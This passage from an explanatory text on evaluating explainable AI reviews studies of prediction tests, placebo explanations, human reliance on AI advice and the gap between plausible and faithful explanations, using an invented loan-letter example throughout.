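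Such answers reveal mistakes that a rating would hide, but people can't always put what they have learned into words. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants, who saw wavy lines on a graph and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heat map showed participants where to look, but not which class the line belonged to. After 20 practice lines with feedback and 20 test lines without, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

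Of the 51 people whose heat maps marked exactly the right stretch, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, while nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without grasping the rule, or known the rule but been unable to describe it. Scoring the descriptions also involves judgement. Baer and colleagues' two coders initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

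### Predicting the model's decisions

The task Baer and colleagues set is called forward simulation: a person sees an input and predicts what the model will do with it. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. (Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version asked people to come up with a change that would produce a desired output.)

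The lender could ask whether the refused applicant would have been approved with €3,000 more income and €3,000 less debt. The extra income would add 2.4 points and the lower debt 1.8, raising the score from 36 to 40.2, so the lender would approve. The letter does not give this answer, but readers can work it out from the separate income and debt changes in the letter.

A prediction test can easily measure the wrong thing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used four rules to prevent this:

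- Test people on cases whose explanations they have not seen. The lender's letter begins with the score and the pass mark, so anyone who has the letter can predict the refusal without understanding it.
- Measure how well people predict after seeing the same examples without explanations. People can learn a lot about a lender from its past decisions alone.
- Include as many cases that the model gets wrong as cases it gets right. Otherwise people can score well by working out the true answer for themselves, such as who is likely to repay.
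- Require a prediction for every case. Some explanations are rules that cover only a few inputs, and these would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

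Only two of the 20 results that Hase and Bansal report for individual methods were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In those two, LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, and a method that compares each case with a typical one raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 10 points from 63%. Each combination of method and dataset had only about four tests, so one unusually good or bad student could greatly affect the result. Part of any gain could also come from practice, because no group studied the examples twice without explanations.

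Software can carry out a rough version of the test before people do. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training programs to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. With 16 training examples, the programs ranked the options in the same order as Hase and Bansal's students had, although the human figures also included counterfactual questions:

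| Explanation | Program's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Anchors (rules that fix the output) | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The program was more accurate in every case. It can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people will find it.

Researchers now also use prediction tests on language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether feature attributions put into words, or the reasons a model gives for its answer, help predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs.

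### The placebo group

An explanation can affect people merely by being present. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to calculate her calorie needs.

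The placebo explanation had about the same effect as the real one. Nine of the ten people in the placebo group said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten in the real-explanation group and two in the group without explanations. Eight people in the placebo group felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six in the real-explanation group. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in the placebo group and four in the real-explanation group chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

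Each group had only ten people, all German and with a background in IT, so these numbers are only suggestive. The four people in the placebo group who chose salad may also have been responding to a promise rather than to an empty reason. Both sets of texts said that the recommended meal would give the best result, and these four said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies use a placebo group as a baseline, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used one in a large experiment on feature attributions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is flawed, because almost any explanation that is not obviously false will increase satisfaction.

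Suppose the lender tests its letters on three groups, who study past applications and then predict its decisions on new ones. The group without letters gets 62% right, the placebo group 66% and the group with real letters 70%. The real letters improve accuracy by 8 points, but only 4 of those points come from their content. The placebo contains no information about the formula, so its 4-point gain must come from something else, perhaps from people reading the applications more carefully. Without the placebo group, the lender would credit the content of its letters with all 8 points.

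A placebo has to look like a sensible explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when they saw explanations that made little sense to a human. A lender that used gibberish as its placebo would lower the baseline and make its real letters look better than they are.

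### When ratings and performance disagree

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped students answer counterfactual questions. Students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods, although it did not clearly improve their predictions on either dataset. Seeing four kinds of evidence may well make readers feel better informed, even if it doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

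Baer and colleagues found a similar gap by making some of their heat maps wrong. Three of their four groups saw highlighting that had shifted away from the stretch that decided the class:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

The fourth group, with an overlap of 85%, averaged 63%, but it was unclear from the study whether this was a real drop from 69%. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, people's predictions were little better than chance, yet well over a third of them still said they understood. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, and mostly unrelated when they were not. Users of a real system can't tell whether its heat maps are fully correct, so they can't know when to trust their own sense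 of understanding.

Prediction tests can mislead researchers too. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, people predicted whether the AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the second, people made that judgement themselves with the AI's help.

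People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made the judgement themselves preferred and trusted ingredient lists. But the second group recognised the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals, so the lender would have got the wrong answer by asking loan officers which explanation they liked while they worked.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study an explanation they might only skim in real life. Their study used a low-stakes subject, meals, and compared only two designs, so it does not show that prediction tests are usually misleading. These tests suit some users better than others. An applicant deciding whether to reapply needs to predict what the lender will do, whereas a loan officer needs to spot a bad recommendation.

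Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) scored understanding and experience separately. They gave 240 people cause-and-effect diagrams, such as one showing how private tutoring influences exam results. Half the participants also read a direct explanation of the relationships, and the other half read a story containing the same facts. Six questions tested causal discrimination, for instance whether people could tell a real effect from a link between two things that share a cause. Participants also rated six aspects of their experience on seven-point scales.

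The story made people feel more present in the situation than the direct text did, with average ratings of 5.77 and 5.22. Its effect on accuracy was much less certain. Readers of the story answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and readers of the direct text 87.9%, but the study's main analysis could not rule out that the story made no difference or even lowered accuracy. A second statistical method found a small benefit, mostly on questions about which variables to hold constant when measuring a total effect.

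More than three-quarters of the participants got all six questions right, so the test was too easy to show much difference between the texts. The study also measured each aspect of the experience with only one question. It supports separate scoring but provides little evidence about XAI methods, because the texts explained diagrams that researchers had drawn up and checked rather than the outputs of a trained model.

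### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They then filtered for terms that suggested tests with people, which left 253 papers. They read these, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

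The true share is almost certainly higher, because the second filter was narrow. It searched only titles and abstracts, and a paper passed only if "human", "user" or a similar word came just before one of seven terms, such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Neither "study" nor "participants" counted. A paper whose abstract said "we conducted a user study with 200 participants" could fail the filter, and Suh and colleagues would have counted it as untested. Buçinca and colleagues' abstract mentions two online experiments and an in-person study but has no phrase that would pass.

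Such a search is difficult partly because other researchers must be able to repeat it. The team's librarian told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that a documented search is hard to get right because it allows only one attempt. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their 0.7% figure were ten times too low, the share would still be only 7%. But they also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users, so the 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

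Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 XAI papers that contained user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Even if all 607 had been among the 18,254, they would have made up only 3.3%, so tests with people would still be uncommon. The comparison is rough because the two teams searched differently.

Many of the tests are also poor. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most user studies lack one or more basic elements: enough detail for others to repeat them, a discussion of their limits, a baseline or a placebo. Most also have participants and settings that differ considerably from those in real use. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they examined did not report how many people took part. Some papers asked people only whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others compared a new explanation with one that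 was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.

### A test protocol

A team with a modest budget can avoid most of these faults. The steps below are for the lender's letter, but they would suit most explanations of single decisions.

1. Decide what the explanation is for, and choose one main measure to match. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, for example, did not measure how well people and the AI performed as a team, because that was not the aim of their explanations. The lender wants applicants to know what affects its decisions, so it chooses the share of new decisions that people predict correctly. For loan officers, it would measure their decisions instead.

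2. Compare the letters with the model before anyone reads them. If a letter misstates the formula, people who understand it perfectly will learn the wrong thing.

3. Recruit people who resemble the real readers, and record their schooling and their experience with AI. For this letter, that means people who might apply for a loan, including some who use screen readers.

4. Write the placebo. It should have the same length, layout and tone as the real letter, for example: "We used the details in your application to calculate a score, because our decisions depend on this score." It should contain no figures and name no factors. Use only invented applicants, since nobody should get an empty explanation of their own refusal, and tell the placebo group the truth afterwards.

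5. Assign people at random to no letter, the placebo or the real letter. Every group then studies the same 20 past applications and the lender's decisions on them. The only difference is the letter that comes with each application.

6. Ask for predictions on 20 new applications without letters. Half should be approvals, and everyone must answer every question. Include cases that common sense would get wrong, such as two applicants who differ only in their postcode, one with 36 points and the other with 46. If the lender knows which past borrowers repaid, it should also balance the cases its score judged correctly against those it judged wrongly.

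7. Add a few counterfactual questions, like the one about €3,000 more income and €3,000 less debt. Then ask people to say in their own words what the lender takes into account. Two people who don't know which group an answer came from should score these descriptions.

8. Leave ratings until the end and report each question separately. They can show that a letter is tiring or insulting to read, but they should not decide whether it works.

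9. Try the whole test on a few people first. If nearly everyone gets everything right, as in Deng and colleagues' study, make the questions harder.

10. Calculate how many people the main comparison needs. Baer and colleagues estimated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so the 4-point difference between placebo and real letters would take about 4.6 times as many, or 230 per group. At the £3 per person that Baer and colleagues paid, three such groups would cost about £2,070 before fees. People who resemble real applicants may well cost more to recruit.

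11. Write down in advance the smallest improvement over the placebo that would justify using the letter, and what the lender will do if the result falls short. Registering this plan publicly, as Baer and colleagues did, makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later.

12. Report the spread of scores as well as the average, with the exact texts, the questions and the number of people excluded. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard reporting guidelines so that others can compare studies. The spread matters because Baer and colleagues' average of 69% combined one group of people who predicted very well with another who were close to guessing. If the lender finds the same split, its next step is to interview the people who were guessing, since a small change to the wording may do nothing for them.

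## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Designers hope that a sound explanation will persuade someone, such as a loan officer, to accept an AI system's good advice, and that a strange explanation will expose bad advice. Experiments support the first hope more than the second. Explanations often make people follow an AI system more, even when it is wrong, so their effect on decisions depends heavily on whether the AI or the person is the better judge.

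### Team accuracy and the two reliance ratios

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that a person gets right with an AI system's advice. It does not measure what the advice contributed, because an officer who approves a good applicant after the AI recommends approval might have done so anyway.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people to decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. They then calculated two ratios:

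- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If someone keeps their answer after matching advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

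Suppose a loan officer and an AI system each assess the same 100 applications, and we know which applicants would repay. Working alone, the officer is right in 70 cases and the AI in 80. After the lender adds explanations, AI reliance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and self-reliance falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Team right without explanations | Team right with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
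| Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 78 |

The calculation assumes that the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with. As the only possible answers are approval and refusal, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The team's score is therefore:

Team accuracy = 55 + 25 × AI reliance + 15 × self-reliance

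Explanations raise the team's score by two, although the officer now accepts wrong advice in 12 of 15 cases instead of nine. The officer is no better at judging the advice. When the officer and the AI disagree, the officer follows 60% of both the right and the wrong advice without explanations, and 80% of both with them. The team gains only because the AI is right in more of these disagreements than the officer is. If the officer had been right in 25 of them and the AI in 15, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score from 74 to 72.

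The lender would still do better by letting the AI decide alone. With AI reliance at 0.8, the team beats the AI only if self-reliance is above one-third. An officer who always knew which advice to follow would get 95 right.

Researchers have not agreed on these ratios as a standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether they agree or are valid across tasks. When the person and the AI were both right throughout, one approach counts the case as appropriate reliance, but the two ratios exclude it. This makes results from different studies hard to compare unless the researchers publish the underlying counts.

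### Experiments with explained advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people recruited online, who each saw 16 hotel reviews and judged whether they were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted with LIME. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews on which it was right only half the time.

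| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations. Without highlighting, people followed right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 28.1%, so they barely distinguished between the two. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and about 30.6%. But the rise in AI reliance was only just statistically significant, and people with highlighting did not do significantly better than they had alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, and neither group met that standard.

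Other explanations have had effects closer to those in the invented loan example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples produced higher AI reliance (willingness to accept good advice) than explanations based only on features. But they also lowered self-reliance (the ability to resist bad advice) by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation.

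*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight earlier studies in which explained advice had improved people's performance, and concluded that in each case the AI would have done better still without the people. In a study of predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, for example, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 0.81, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a weakness in the studies, because when the AI outperforms people, anything that makes them follow its advice more often looks like an improvement.

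They therefore designed experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. A comparison group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other assisted groups also saw an explanation.

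Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also gave the case for its second choice. An adaptive version included the case for the second choice only when the AI was unsure. LIME generated some of the highlights in the reviews, and one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases for the rest. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they saw an explanation of the AI's answer as well, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

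With book reviews, however, people corrected the AI's mistakes somewhat more often when they saw an explanation of its answer. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors. The adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended, but this did not significantly improve accuracy, which also depends on whether people can work out a better answer themselves.

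Later work has found similar results with explanations written in ordinary language. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding these explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution that the gain in appropriate reliance is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

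### Showing people the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ruled out poor explanations as the cause of these results by showing people the model itself, rather than an approximation like LIME's. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula, much like the lender's.

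The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups received a model's predictions, one for each combination of a visible or hidden formula and two or eight features. The fifth group had no model. All four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between them came from the presentation.

People who could read the two-feature model's formula were best at predicting its output. They followed its predictions no more closely than people using an eight-feature model with a hidden formula, although following them more closely would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but larger errors than the model alone.

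The experiment used its last two apartments to test whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could read the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same result.

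The most likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could read the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of the readable formula nearly disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

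A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore make people worse at catching errors, even when it passes a prediction test, as the two-feature formula did. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied members of the public, and estate agents might notice an unusual number of bathrooms whatever else was on the screen. A lender could easily try two remedies with its own staff: asking the officer for a provisional decision before showing the score, and flagging unusual applications.

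### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a sensible choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully.

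In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. They did not help when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer almost as quickly without them. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

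This account fits many of the disappointing results. Highlighted words in a beer review do not show whether the review is positive overall, so the reader still has to read the whole review. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a line drawn through a wall is plainly wrong. Highlighting cannot make it as plain to a loan officer that an applicant will default, but an explanation could point to a payslip that contradicts the income on the form.

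Checking the evidence may also be a different habit from reading the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used AI explanations more reported relying on the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less. These results are correlational and cannot show which came first, since people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

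### What the meta-analyses found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, which makes its findings less dependent on one task or group of participants. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

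Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that roughly half of the results came from systems that explained their advice, and that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) summarises an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant difference between AI assistance with and without explanations.

These averages combine explanations that help with explanations that do harm, and tasks with plenty of room for improvement with tasks that have almost none, so they do not show that every explanation is useless. They also predate current language models, which can answer follow-up questions. Still, given these averages, the burden of proof is on a developer who claims that explanations will make staff better at catching mistakes.

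### Judging an explanation by the decision it serves

Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should start with the decision an explanation is meant to improve. A researcher would have to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the information available, and a score for each outcome. For the loan officer, the actions are approval and refusal, and the unknown fact is whether the applicant will repay.

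Their analysis starts with an imaginary decision-maker who uses every piece of information perfectly. A typical explanation is worthless to this person. A feature attribution, for example, is calculated from the application and the model's output, so it adds no information about the applicant. Explanations can help real officers only because officers overlook information in the file or misjudge its importance.

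This leads to three measures of an explanation's value. Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and that perfect use of the application data would give 90 correct decisions.

| Measure | What it compares | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Perfect use of the case information with the best fixed decision for everyone | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Human-complementary value | Perfect use of the case information with the best use of people's existing decisions | 90 − 76 = 14 |
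| Behavioural value | People's decisions with and without the explanation | 78 − 76 = 2 |

The best fixed decision is to approve everyone, which is right 60 times. With the AI's advice but no explanation, the officer is right 76 times and could in principle be right 14 more times. With the explanation, the officer is right only two more times. A researcher who saw only this two-point gain could not tell whether the explanation was poor or the task had little room for improvement.

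Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments. In a study of fake hotel reviews, heat maps improved people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and showing similar examples improved it by about 8. But highlighting random words improved it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. People were poor at the task without help, so they had a lot of room to improve.

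Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' study, where the effects of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure, but they made this claim after the results were known. A fairer test would be to apply the method to an experiment that nobody has run yet.

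The choice of score can reverse the conclusion about whether explanations help. In the loan example, explanations corrected five decisions and spoiled three. If the five were good applicants whom the officer had previously refused, and each loan earns €1,000, the lender gains €5,000. If the three were bad applicants whom the officer now approves, and each default costs €10,000, the lender loses €30,000. The explanations would then improve accuracy but cost the lender a net €25,000.

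The method also needs cases with known right answers. A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but never whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could estimate this from similar borrowers, but the estimate would be least reliable for the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often exclude estimates of uncertainty from explainable AI. The probability that a recommendation is right bears directly on whether to follow it. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the comparison group, which saw confidence figures but no explanations, did as well as any other group.

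### The argument about foundations

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weak practical record comes from researchers developing methods before deciding what an explanation is, what properties it needs, how to test it and what people will do with it. The paper does not call for a halt to work on methods, and it exempts research that studies the inside of models for scientific understanding.

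Researchers used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what the explanation was meant to achieve. It found that 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness and 11% reported a user study. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked only 25 of the more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of those 25.

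They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Slightly more than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Some 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

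Even so, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and 32% said moderately. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey. But many respondents were trying to debug models or understand data, and experiments on assisted decisions do not measure whether explanations help with either task. For example, an explanation can help a developer discover that a horse classifier relies on a copyright tag, even if it would not help anyone recognise a horse.

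The position paper ends with a checklist for new research: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the project, Srinivas (2026) admits that the team's own papers do not necessarily meet all five criteria. He recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped organise on practical uses of XAI attracted surprisingly few papers about applications.

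Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the objection that theory usually follows practice in machine learning. Deep learning advanced for years without much theory, but its developers could see their systems becoming more accurate. Researchers in explainability have no comparable signal, so they cannot tell which of their many methods are improvements.

Both papers recommend testing explanations on real tasks, but they disagree about whether faithfulness is necessary. Guo and colleagues hold that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, except for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. That exception might cover a loan officer, but it does not cover an applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan.

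### Contest, learning and accountability

Helping the person who receives the advice make better decisions is only one purpose of an explanation. An explanation can also help the refused applicant, who does not make the lending decision. If the missed payment in the applicant's file was a recording mistake, the lender's letter would let the applicant notice it and have it corrected, which would turn the refusal into an approval. An experiment that gave loan officers fixed files and counted their right answers would not measure this benefit. Contesting a decision is also a legal right in the EU, whether or not explanations improve accuracy.

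People may also learn from explanations. Bansal and colleagues list teaching among the uses of explanations, with translation and content moderation as examples, but deliberately limit their own study to assisted decisions. To test learning, a researcher would take the AI away afterwards and see whether people had improved. Wanting to learn isn't enough, since the health workers in Uttar Pradesh hoped to learn from pictures they had misread.

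Accountability is harder to measure. A reader who replied to Hullman's post pointed out that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use an AI system that cannot be questioned, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Explanations could help by making the system acceptable. But the experiments suggest that a radiologist who reads a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may approve the answer and feel that they have checked it.

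Another reader imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle. If the borrower later defaulted, a score based on repayment would count the approval as a mistake caused by the explanation, even though many people would think the officer did the right thing. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly.

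Guo and colleagues' method can cover some of these purposes. An applicant deciding whether to challenge a refusal also faces uncertainty, because a challenge takes time and the file may not contain a mistake. The lender could test whether its letters help people challenge refusals when they have good reason to. Respect for the applicant is harder to score, and some people would want the lender to give its reasons even if nobody acted on them.

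These purposes require explanations with different content. A loan officer deciding when to overrule the AI may need little more than a reliable confidence figure, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reasons for it.

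## Why can an explanation that people like be wrong about the model?

People refused a loan can judge whether the lender's letter is clear and its reasons sound right, but they cannot tell whether those are the real reasons. If developers choose between explanations by asking such readers for ratings, they will tend to pick reasons that sound right, even when the model used different ones.

### Ratings reward agreement with the reader

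People who rate an explanation cannot see the computation behind it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Raters therefore compare the explanation with what they already believe about the subject, such as loans, horses or tumours. If a developer keeps the version with the best ratings, it will be the one that agrees most with those beliefs, whether or not the model works that way.

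Suppose the lender tries two letters, one giving all four factors and the other giving only the missed payment and the debts. Most readers expect a lender to care about debts, and many would find the postcode odd or offensive. If the short letter gets better ratings, the lender adopts it. Everything in that letter is true, but it leaves out the postcode, which still counts in the formula.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts simplification as persuasion, so a persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. But users who have a mistaken idea of the model can rate an explanation highly because it matches that idea.

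Herman expects the problem to grow as a field matures, because researchers publish the methods that score best and build new ones on them, often without knowing which features raised the scores. Herman argues that a bias could build up this way but gives no data on how large it has become. The main remedy Herman proposes is to build the most faithful explanation first and then adapt it for the reader. A researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. The lender would calculate all four attributions before shortening the letter, and could then see what each shorter version left out.

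If a model relies on sensible things, people will usually like a faithful explanation of it. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, set out how a measure of plausibility would score each combination:

| What the model relies on | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Something people find sensible | High score | Low score |
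| Something people find strange | Low score | Could be either |

Ratings are therefore least reliable when a model has learned something strange, which is when a developer most needs the explanation. A rater who expected the horse classifier's map to highlight the horse would give a lower rating to one that highlighted the copyright tag.

Automatic scores can have the same fault if they rely on human expectations. The Pointing Game, for example, checks whether the most important pixel in a saliency map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Wang and Wang tried it on a handwritten-digit classifier simple enough that they knew exactly what each pixel contributed. They changed the weights so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. This didn't change the model's answers, so its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the explanation now correctly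 showed the corner pixel as the largest contributor, so its Pointing Game result fell from 100% to 0%.

The example is contrived, and the corner pixel doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model chose a 7 rather than a 1. But a researcher who relied on the score would have wrongly blamed the explanation for something the model did.

### Why plausibility is a poor goal

Jacovi and Goldberg extended the argument in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). People explain things for several purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. An explanation meant to persuade a refused loan applicant serves the lender, not the applicant, who wants to understand the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation can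 then hide the mistake.

One invented example is a system that judges whether film reviews are positive. One part selects words from the review, and a second part gives a verdict based only on those words. Researchers often call the selected words a faithful explanation, because nothing else in the review was available to the second part.

A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. In the system's training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed". The developers have also trained the first part of the system to select the kinds of words that people highlight, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The first part can therefore respond to "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the second part, which still gives a negative verdict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive,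 but a user who saw only "disappointed" highlighted would not guess this.

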